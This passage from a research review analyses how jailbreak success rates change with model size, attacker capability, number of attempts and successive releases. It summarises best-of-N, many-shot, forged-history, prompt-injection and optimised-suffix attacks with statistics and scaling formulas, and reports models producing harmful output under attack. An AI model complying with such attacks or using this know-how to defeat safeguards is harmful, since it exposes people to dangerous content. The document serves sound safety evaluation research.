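Two other models also depart from the trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had a success rate of 25.4% with templates, while the much larger Mixtral-8x7B had 41.0%. Mixtral is the oldest model in the set and uses only about 13 of its 47 billion parameters for each token, so its age and effective size could both be responsible.

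### Attacks that work better on larger models

Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) found the opposite trend in *Turning Logic Against Itself*, using POATE, an attack they developed that exploits a model's ability to reason about opposites. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of five families. The larger one was more vulnerable, by an average of about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on three sets of 50 requests. They attribute this to larger models being better at reasoning and following instructions.

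With 50 requests, a 10-point difference between two models could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for an average over five pairs of models and three sets of requests. A response counted as harmful only if both GPT-4 and a human reader labeled it harmful, which makes false positives less likely. The comparison between OpenAI models is the weakest because OpenAI released them at different times and has not published their sizes.

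Meng and colleagues found a similar trend for attacks that insert a forged conversation history. Larger models were generally more vulnerable in most families, but not in Llama 3. They attribute the trend to a conflict between usefulness and safety, and the exception to the later cutoff of Llama 3 70B's training data. The cutoff explanation somewhat undermines the explanation for the trend, because their analysis assumes that models in a family share the same safety training.

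Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, tested more sizes and found that the middle ones were the most vulnerable. They optimised attacks separately against each open model, using its internal gradients, and then converted the results into ordinary text. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 38.4% | 19.8% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 71.6% | 26.4% |

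Jailbreak success rates peaked at 9 billion parameters for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma 3. In the Llama family, they kept rising from 1 billion to 11 billion parameters, the largest size tested. For Qwen2.5, success rates generally rose with size up to 14 billion parameters but were lower at 32 billion, so the apparent effect of size depends on which models a study compares.

### Whether the attack's difficulty explains the direction

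One explanation for these results is that whether larger models are easier or harder to jailbreak depends on how much skill the attack requires of the model. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model comply with 90%, 70% and 30% of the harmful requests they understand. If all three understand an attack perfectly, its success rate falls with size. If they understand a harder attack 30%, 80% and 95% of the time, its success rates are 27%, 56% and about 29%, so the medium model is the most vulnerable. These invented numbers produce a peak like the one in the JailBound results, but a study of the same models could also find only a rise or only a fall, depending on which sizes it tested.

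Some of the evidence fits. Pal's templates were mostly easy to follow and worked less well on larger models, while POATE requires more reasoning and worked better on them. Niloy and Rahaman's results also fit. Placing a request in a hypothetical scenario succeeded 82% of the time on their smallest model and 32% on their largest, whereas encoding or otherwise obscuring it succeeded about equally often on both, at 60% and 62%. However, those two models come from different developers, and nobody has checked the judge's labels against reliable human ones.

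Meng and colleagues ran a better test by trying several attacks on the same models. The table shows how success rates on one set of requests changed from the smaller to the larger model in each of three families.

| Attack | Llama 3, 8B to 70B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Gemma 2, 9B to 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged history with a partial answer | 57.1% to 1.0% | 0.0% to 21.7% | 90.6% to 87.7% |
| Forged history with a word-substitution task | 60.2% to 22.5% | 65.4% to 73.5% | 28.7% to 39.4% |
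| Request hidden in fragments | 30.0% to 11.2% | 0.2% to 19.0% | 69.8% to 68.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 5.0% to 12.3% | 7.1% to 9.0% | 11.2% to 25.4% |
| Request rewritten as part of an ordinary task | 25.6% to 19.0% | 32.7% to 21.7% | 48.7% to 47.3% |
| Prompts written by another model | 0.6% to 11.7% | 1.1% to 15.8% | 14.2% to 20.8% |

The difficulty of decoding a prompt does not appear to determine whether an attack works better on larger models. Attacks that make the target substitute words or reassemble fragments worked better on the larger model in Llama 3.1 but worse in Llama 3. Prompts written by another model, which need no decoding, worked better on the larger model in all three families.

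The two Llama columns are the strongest evidence that difficulty isn't the main explanation. Both use the same attacks and parameter counts, yet the effect of size reverses for three of the six attacks. Something else about the models must cause the difference, and safety training is the obvious candidate. Both forms of history forging worked on more than half of the requests to Llama 3 8B, but the one with a partial answer never worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Meng and colleagues suspect that Meta had fixed that weakness by then.

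Pal also cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek, in which the success rate of the gradient-based text search rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. The target model doesn't have to solve or decode anything in this attack, so the difficulty explanation doesn't predict the rise.

Safety training can't fully explain the results either. Between the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, attack success fell from 70.8% to 51.2% in Pal's experiment but rose from 38.4% to 57.8% in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments used the same models with the same safety training, except that Pal's were compressed. The studies used different attacks and judges, and the attacks in JailBound were tailored to each target, so their strength may have varied with model size. Difficulty could be part of the reason, but Wu and colleagues did not test what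 caused their pattern.

The difficulty explanation is therefore probably right for some attacks, especially those that small models cannot follow at all, but it does not reliably predict whether larger models will be easier or harder to jailbreak.

The table lists the direction that each study found as models got larger.

| Study | Parameters | Type of attack | Direction as size rises |
|---|---|---|---|
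| Ganguli and colleagues | 2.7 to 52 billion | Conversations with crowdworkers | Harder for reinforcement-learning models on automated scores, but no clear trend in human ratings |
| Mazeika and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | Four attack methods | No trend, except easier for copyrighted text |
| Howe and colleagues | 7.6 million to 14 billion | Added strings of text | Mixed without safety training, harder for safety-trained chat models |
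| Pal | 0.5 to 72 billion within families | Published templates | Harder, although hosting also changed |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Up to 70 billion | Reasoning about opposites | Easier |
| Meng and colleagues | Up to 70 billion | Forged conversation history | Easier in most families, harder in Llama 3 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.5 to 35 billion | Prompts optimised for each model | Easiest at middle sizes in three families |
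| Niloy and Rahaman | 3 to 14 billion, across developers | Five types of prompt | Harder, but not statistically significant |

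## What stronger attackers and more attempts do to the success rate

Most of the experiments on model size used a fixed set of attacks and a fixed number of tries. Real attackers improve as models do, because they can use newer models to write their prompts and automate thousands of attempts. A new model may therefore be no safer against current attackers, even if it resists last year's attackers better than its predecessor did.

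### The gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov and colleagues measured how jailbreak success depends on the capability of both the attacker and the target. Their attackers were language models that imitated human testers, writing prompts and revising them after a refusal. The 2026 revision of the study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. Each attacker tried 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request.

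They measured capability by the share of MMLU-Pro questions a model answers correctly, and converted it to log-odds. If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is the more capable model. An attacker that scores 0.8 has a gap of about 0.98 over a target that scores 0.6. The ASR follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

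$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta + b)}}.$$

Here $k$ sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and $b$ sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable.

More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. The second finding supports the optimistic view, since it implies that a more capable target is harder for the same attacker to jailbreak. But the predicted success rate depends only on the difference in capability between the two models, so it doesn't change if attackers and targets improve by the same amount in log-odds. For a model that is already released, the predicted success rate rises every year, because the model's score stays the same while attackers' scores rise.

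Four early Llama models did not fit the curve, presumably because Meta's safety training differed from other developers'.

### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how well humans will do against future models. They treated a human attacker as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, and set $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. With those values, the formula gives the following success rates for some example targets:

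| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted human ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.77 | 91% |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.90 | −0.02 | 30% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |
| 0.99 | −2.42 | 0.7% |

If this forecast is right, human testers will eventually stop finding jailbreaks, and developers will need strong models to test strong models.

The first reason to doubt the prediction is that MMLU-Pro does not measure safety training. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers have generally put more work into making newer models refuse. The benchmark score may therefore be a proxy for that work. If so, a developer that improved capability without improving safety training would not get the predicted benefit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks like an example. Although it is a 2026 model, FAR.AI's testers needed only about 15 minutes to get an attack working on every request they tried.

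Exam scores are also only a rough measure of skill at jailbreaking. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Qwen3 235B, a large model, generally failed as an attacker because it often told the target its strategy or the questions it planned to ask, a habit that benchmark scores would not have predicted. Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant target, probably in large part because of Anthropic's safety training. It received the highest harm score on only 2.86% of the test items.

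Finally, human attackers' capability is not fixed, since they can use AI tools too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared two automated searches for universal jailbreaks, one that combined attack techniques at random and one that followed experts' guidance. On the susceptible models, the guided search found about ten times as many as the random one. Human knowledge evidently still helped a lot in 2026, including against Grok 4.5. Neither search found a universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the forecast but also with Anthropic and OpenAI simply having invested more in defence.

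The forecast predicts a gradual decline in the success rate, and a human who faces an equally capable target should still succeed on 30% of requests, so this evidence doesn't refute it outright. But the forecast is weak evidence that capability alone will stop humans from jailbreaking models.

Attackers can develop prompts on one model and use them to jailbreak another. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, tested this and suggests that prompts transfer especially well when the source model is more capable or more safety-aware than the target. If so, access to an advanced model would help an attacker jailbreak weaker ones.

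### What repeated attempts do to one request

An attacker without a better method can try again. If each try at a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is $1-(1-p)^N$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 tries.

A test set contains many requests, and $p$ differs between them. Averaging over the requests gives

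$$\text{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^N\big].$$

The average of $p$ determines the success rate for a single try, but the rate over many tries depends on how $p$ varies across requests. The table shows three invented models, all with a single-try ASR of 1%. In the first, every request has $p = 0.01$. In the second, $p$ varies smoothly, with many requests close to zero (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5). In the third, one request in ten has $p = 0.1$ and the rest never succeed.

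| Tries per request | Same $p$ for every request | Smooth spread of $p$ | One request in ten breakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 78% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 93% | 10% |

A test with one try per request could not distinguish these models. For a given single-try success rate, a more uneven spread of $p$ across requests can only lower the success rate over many tries, because extra tries are wasted on requests that have already been broken or that almost never break.

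### Where power laws come from

In the middle column, the share of requests still unbroken falls from 22% to 7% between 1,000 and 10,000 tries, and would fall by a factor of about 3.2 with each further tenfold increase in tries. This power law may seem odd, because for any single request the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially.

The explanation lies in the requests with very small $p$. After $N$ tries, the attacker has probably broken most requests with $p$ well above $1/N$ and few of those with $p$ well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/N$. More exactly, $(1-p)^N$ is close to $e^{-Np}$ when $p$ is small. If the density of requests near $p = 0$ is $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$, then for large $N$

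$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \int_0^\infty c\,p^{\alpha-1}e^{-Np}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a constant once $\alpha$ is fixed. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are nearly unbreakable, so extra tries help slowly. (In the middle column, $\alpha$ is 0.5.)

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that a density of that form produces a power law and that, under mild conditions, a power law in the average requires such a density. In real jailbreak data, they found exponential curves for individual requests and a power law in the average for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose success rate rose faster than any power law because it had no requests with extremely small $p$ to slow the rise.

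### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The jailbreak data came from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), which measured how success grows with the number of tries on leading models. The attack makes small random changes to a harmful request, sends it, and repeats until an answer succeeds or the tries run out. The researchers tested 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 tries each. Because so many tries give an automated judge many chances to err, they reviewed every apparent success by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

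| Model | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 11% to 15% | 50% |

When the researchers sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. Running the attack on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request cost only $9 for the whole test.

With 500 tries, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same requests repeated unchanged. Luck also plays a large part. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again at the same temperature, it worked only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found no pattern linking particular alterations to particular requests.

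They fitted the results with

$$-\ln \text{ASR}(N) = a\,N^{-b}.$$

When ASR is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of unbroken requests, so the equation is the same power law as before. If $b$ were 0.3, raising ASR from 50% to 71% would halve the left side and take about ten times as many tries. The exponent $b$ was similar for many of the models, while $a$ varied a lot. Forecasts of the success rates after 10,000 tries, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates.

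Requests that were hard to jailbreak on one model were usually hard on the others too, with rank correlations mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The spread of $p$ therefore seems to come partly from the requests and not only from the individual models. A test set with more of these hard requests will produce a flatter curve for every model, which affects comparisons across studies.

The study also offers a little evidence about capability. Hughes and colleagues ran a version of the attack with the request written inside an image, using 7,200 tries:

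| More capable model | ASR | Less capable model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |

The more capable model was harder to jailbreak in all three pairs, even with thousands of attempts. But three pairs is a small sample, and safety training may explain the largest difference, since the Claude models come from different releases.

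### Predicting the curve from fewer tries

Running thousands of tries is expensive, so testers would like to extrapolate from a hundred. But they will underestimate the risk if they estimate $p$ for each request as the share of tries that succeeded and put that into the formula. A request with $p = 0.005$ has a 61% chance of failing on all 100 tries, in which case the tester will estimate $p$ as zero and predict that the request will never succeed. Yet it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

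*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a Beta distribution to the whole set of requests, which allows for values of $p$ too small to have produced a success yet. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, it used 100 tries to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the obvious method.

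A smooth distribution may not fit every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) ran a combined attack with 100 tries per request and found two groups of requests, some that broke on nearly every try and many that broke rarely or never. A single Beta distribution could not represent both. Success rates were still rising after 100 tries, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the unbroken requests were unbreakable.

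### Whether growth turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. They compared plain harmful requests with requests that had optimised strings of text added to them. For plain requests the unbroken share fell as a power law, but with the added strings it could fall much faster:

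$$1 - \text{ASR}(N) \approx C\,N^{-\nu}\,e^{-\mu N}.$$

$\mu$ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have $p$ arbitrarily close to zero, then $\mu = 0$ and only the power law remains. If the attack gives every request some minimum chance of success, $\mu$ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For example, a minimum of 1% would contribute a factor of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, after 1,000 tries.

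The attack produced this faster curve on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model. On a much stronger OpenAI model, which Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5, the curve under attack still looked like a power law. They attribute the difference to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. On this account, some requests remain almost unbreakable under attack only if the model is well defended. The comparison involves one strong and one weak model, so it can't show that capability itself causes the difference.

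Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponential part of the curve may come from the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once the attacker has broken nearly all the others, the rest of the curve depends only on that request, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. Biroli tested this by recalculating the curves for random subsets of his 400 requests. The exponential part began later for larger subsets, as expected if the size of the test set is the cause.

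Biroli also found that the power law does not hold. Its exponent should be constant, but it rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 tries. He replaced the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of $p$ is roughly normally distributed, which produces a curve that keeps getting steeper. He fitted it to results from up to 100 tries and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen2.5 models, compared with 1.7 to 2 for Feng and colleagues' method.

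The choice of judge affected where the curve bent. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponential part began at about 100 tries with a lenient judge. With a stricter judge, it did not appear within 10,000 tries, and Biroli's model predicts it at about 20,000. He had people check a sample without seeing the judges' labels, and they found that only 14% of the responses the lenient judge counted as successes on this model were really harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. An apparent pattern in how jailbreak success grows with more tries can therefore partly reflect judging errors. The prediction method worked about equally well with both judges, which supports the method but doesn't show that the success rates are accurate.

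Biroli's explanation seems more likely for his own data, but he did not rerun Halder and colleagues' experiments, and a strong enough attack could still give $p$ a real minimum above zero. He also tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of his tests altered the model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to its weights, but he found the same structure when he altered the text instead.

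The dispute matters for forecasts about a range of harmful requests, but much less to an attacker who wants the answer to one question. Under either account, that attacker's chance of success depends on the question's $p$ and approaches 1 exponentially as attempts increase.

### When attempts are not independent

All these formulas assume that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal can do better at first but may then run out of ideas. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models with automated attacks and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it. The best attack succeeded on 8.8% of requests to Fable 5.1, 8.5% to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to Fable 5. Almost all successes came from attacks that adapted to refusals, usually within the first one or two revisions.

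*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* reports a similar curve for four kinds of attack, with success rising with the attacker's computing power and then levelling off at a ceiling. Methods that rewrite prompts used computing power more efficiently than methods that optimise a string of text. A curve has this shape when an attack can succeed on some requests but never on the rest, as in the third invented model. However, the ceiling depends on the attack as much as on the model, so a new kind of attack could raise it.

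### Many examples in one prompt

Attackers can also put more material into a single attempt. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern. The attack became practical because newer models accept much longer prompts. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Anil and colleagues identified it in 2024 and showed it worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta.

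Anil and colleagues measured how likely the model considers a given harmful answer after $n$ examples. If that probability is $q$, its negative logarithm falls as a power law:

$$-\ln q \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

(This $\alpha$ describes how fast the model learns from the examples and is unrelated to the spread of $p$.) Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $-\ln q$ starts at 4, so $q$ is about 2%. Four times as many examples would halve $-\ln q$ and raise $q$ to 14%, and sixteen times as many would raise it to 37%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports the same kind of curve in Llama 3.1 8B.

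Anil and colleagues also found that larger models learned faster from the examples, so they needed fewer of them. This is among the more direct evidence for the pessimistic view, since the attack uses the ability to pick up a task from examples, which is also what makes large models useful. In "Bigger Is Safer", by contrast, larger models were often harder to mislead with wrong labels. However, a wrong label contradicts a model's existing knowledge of a text, whereas an example of compliance shows the assistant behaving differently without contradicting any such knowledge.

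Many-shot jailbreaking has become less reliable since 2024. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt with 100 examples succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *PANDAS* (2025) tested open models released after the attack became public and found that more examples did not always help. *PANDAS* suggests that developers may have trained some of these models to resist attacks that use a particular number of examples. But the tests focused on models with about 8 billion parameters, which retain less of a long prompt than larger models do, and this could also partly explain why more examples did not always help.

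*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour as a simple countermeasure. This requires no further training or access to the model's weights.

Many-shot prompting remains useful in combination with other attacks. When Hughes and colleagues added their 100 examples to the random alterations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate fell from about 6,000 to 274. A many-shot prompt that rarely works alone can still raise $p$ enough for repeated tries to succeed.

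### Comparing models at different numbers of attempts

Two models can change places as the number of attempts grows. The clearest recent example comes from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with one existing attack per task and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to the agent's behaviour. These are four of them:

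| Agent's model | Original attack | Up to 64 adaptive attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |

The original attacks succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5, but adaptive attempts succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.5. The other three models each had five or six successful attacks at first, but their success rates ended up 30 percentage points apart with adaptive attempts. Jailbreak success rates may differ from these, but the same reversal is mathematically possible.

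Which attack works better can also depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini, and the one that was better with a single try had fallen behind by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 75% of requests and the other on 93%. A study of capability that uses one attack and one try per request may therefore find a trend that would reverse with more attacks or more tries.

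Comparing models at a single large number of tries can hide differences between them, because both may be close to 100% even if one took a hundred times as many tries to get there. Reporting the whole curve of success rate against number of tries, or the number needed to reach a fixed success rate, is usually more informative. In Feng and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, random alterations took 484 tries per request to reach 95%, while an attack model trained to rewrite prompts took 320.

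An attacker can offset an improvement in safety training by making more attempts. Suppose a new model has one tenth of its predecessor's $p$ on every request, which would look like a tenfold improvement in a single-try test. When $p$ is small, success depends only on the product $Np$, so the attacker can restore the old success rate with ten times as many tries. At the prices Hughes and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, the cost of breaking half of the 159 requests would rise from $9 to about $90. The same improvement could help far more if the developer notices and blocks repeated attempts, but someone running a downloaded model would be limited only by the cost of computing.

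## Jailbreak success across successive model releases

Developers replace their leading models every few months, so for most people the practical question is whether a new model is easier to jailbreak than the one before it. Comparing the two on the same test shows the combined effect of the developer's changes, but it can't isolate the effect of capability.

Testers can keep the attacks the same across models in two ways. They can send identical prompts to each model, which measures how well a new model resists known attacks, or run the same search for new prompts on each one, which measures how well it resists an attacker who adapts to it. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two models is easier to jailbreak.

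### Opposite conclusions about GPT-4

In 2023, two research groups compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disagreed about which was easier to jailbreak. In *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) combined each of 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website with 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They tried every combination five times on each model and judged the 31,200 answers by hand.

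The prompts succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (The paper's text gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but the counts in its table produce that rate for GPT-3.5.) Both models answered every question about political campaigning and government decision-making, where OpenAI seemed to enforce no restrictions. Without those two categories, the rates are 82.9% and 66.1%. The rate fell most for content such as hate and harassment, from 73% to 45%. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 resists better because it understands more of what its answers mean.

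Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, concluded that GPT-4 was more vulnerable to jailbreaking than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. They used the same prompts and scoring for both models. In one test, they instructed the models to ignore OpenAI's policy and be offensive when continuing harmless pieces of text. An automated scorer rated 25 continuations of each text for toxicity, from 0 to 1. The worst continuation of each text averaged 0.76 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Without those instructions, the averages were 0.13 and 0.11.

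In another test, the models had to say whether actions were wrong. With ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 misjudged 6% of 200 immoral actions and GPT-4 misjudged 4%. An explicit instruction to prefer calling wrong actions acceptable raised the error rate to 8.5% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4. A vague instruction to answer like a jailbroken model affected GPT-3.5 more, raising its error rate to 33%, compared with 14% for GPT-4. These results fit the explanation that GPT-4 is better at following instructions precisely.

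Both groups can be right because they tested different things. In Liu's test, a model did well if it detected a forbidden question inside a fictional scene. Wang's tests of toxicity and moral judgement involved no restricted information, and a model did badly if it followed the instructions it was given. Following instructions can also protect information, as it did when Wang and colleagues put personal details such as phone numbers into a conversation and told the models to keep them private. GPT-4 protected every type of detail, while GPT-3.5 leaked several. After three examples of an assistant leaking such details, both models leaked every type.

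Wei and colleagues found that a hostile system message got harmful answers from GPT-4 less often than from GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 follows instructions more closely. For requests that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse, the safety training seems to have outweighed its tendency to follow instructions.

Wang and colleagues also tried to extract real email addresses that the models had probably seen in training. When the prompt included examples from the same email domain, GPT-4 usually recovered more addresses than GPT-3.5, and with five examples it got up to 48% right. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since the examples reveal how an organisation forms its addresses. When the prompt contained only the text that preceded an address in the training data, GPT-4 recovered fewer than GPT-3.5. They think this is because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to decline incomplete prompts.

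### Identical prompts on later models

Liu's comparison may make GPT-4 look more resistant to jailbreaks than it is, because at least some of the prompts were older than the model. The study also shows how quickly prompts go out of date. An early version of one popular role-play jailbreak succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while a version from early March 2023 succeeded in all 200. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI starting to block the older wording.

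The same caution applies to *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which ran 11 published attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models using the same 60 harmful questions. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, especially within the same family.

The judge in this comparison, a small language model, was better than most. It was trained to ignore irrelevant text and to count a response as a success only if it fully answered the original question. The published accuracy figures imply that, in a hand-labelled set, it caught 66 of 73 successes and wrongly accepted 9 of 257 failures. All of those responses came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge may be less accurate on other models. Under this stricter standard, some attacks that rewrite a request until its meaning changes did much worse than their original papers had reported.

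Huang, Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models could be easier to jailbreak than smaller models, because the smaller ones lost track of complicated instructions and gave incoherent answers. So jailbreak success could rise with model size even while it fell in newer releases, presumably because developers had improved their safety training.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) found higher jailbreak success rates on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers had 26 professional red teamers write 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. They sent each prompt once to each of four models, then later sent the same prompts to a newer model from each developer.

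| Older and newer model | Text only | With an image | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% | 19% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% | 9% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% | 62% to 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% | 39% to 34% |

The entire rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from prompts with images. GPT-5 may have understood the images better, but the study did not measure understanding. The paper's figures for the older models are also inconsistent. The main text gives GPT-4o's rate on text prompts as 4.3%, which would turn the small fall in the table into a large rise. The table's figures are probably the intended ones, because they match the changes the paper reports between generations.

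A bigger problem is that different numbers of people judged the two generations, 17 for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. They rated harm from 1 to 5, and any harmful content counted as a success. Most disagreements were about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful, which determines whether it counts as a success, so a slightly stricter group could have raised the newer models' rates. A group that was stricter about everything should have raised all four developers' rates, but two of them fell. Still, raters agreed less about GPT-5 and the Claude models than about most of the others, so strictness could have affected those models more.

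The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright far less often. A model that answers more prompts gives raters more text where they might find mild harm, even if it withholds the dangerous details. Ford and colleagues therefore provide reasonable evidence that a newer model may give more objectionable answers to the same prompts, but only weak evidence that it reveals more restricted information.

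### A new search on each release

Searching for new attacks on each model avoids the problem of old prompts losing their effect. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Subhadip Mitra ran the same automated search on four generations of Google's Gemma models. The search started with 400 harmful requests and combined them with six attack strategies and six encoding options, including no encoding. It kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, then altered and recombined these to produce new attacks. Mitra ran the search three times per model, with 200 rounds of 50 attacks each time, and used the same small Llama model as the judge for every run.

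The success rate in this study is the share of attacks in the final collection that drew a harmful answer, not the share of requests for which an attacker could get one. The table's last three rows give success rates for individual types of harm.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful answers after the search** | **21.3%** | **19.0%** | **33.7%** | **12.3%** |
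| All non-refusals after the search | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Harmful answers to the plain requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

An earlier version of the paper counted every non-refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times as high. Many of those answers were on topic but harmless. The four generations rank in the same order by either measure, with Gemma 3 the most vulnerable and Gemma 4 the least.

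Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But if two models were equally vulnerable, three runs on each would still have no overlap in success rates one time in ten, so Mitra does not claim that the difference is statistically significant. The plain requests offer some independent support, since Gemma 3 gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 400 and Gemma 2 to about 21, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Judging errors could still account for some of the gap. When a larger Llama model checked a sample of top-scoring answers, it agreed with only 74% of the smaller judge's harmful verdicts.

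Mitra suspects that Gemma 3 became easier to jailbreak because it was the first generation to accept images, which required changes to the architecture that may have disrupted the safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images but had the lowest jailbreak success rate, so any such damage was avoidable. Other possible causes are different training data, a different safety training method, and greater capability that gave the search more to exploit. If capability was the cause, something in Gemma 4 more than offset it, since that model is larger still.

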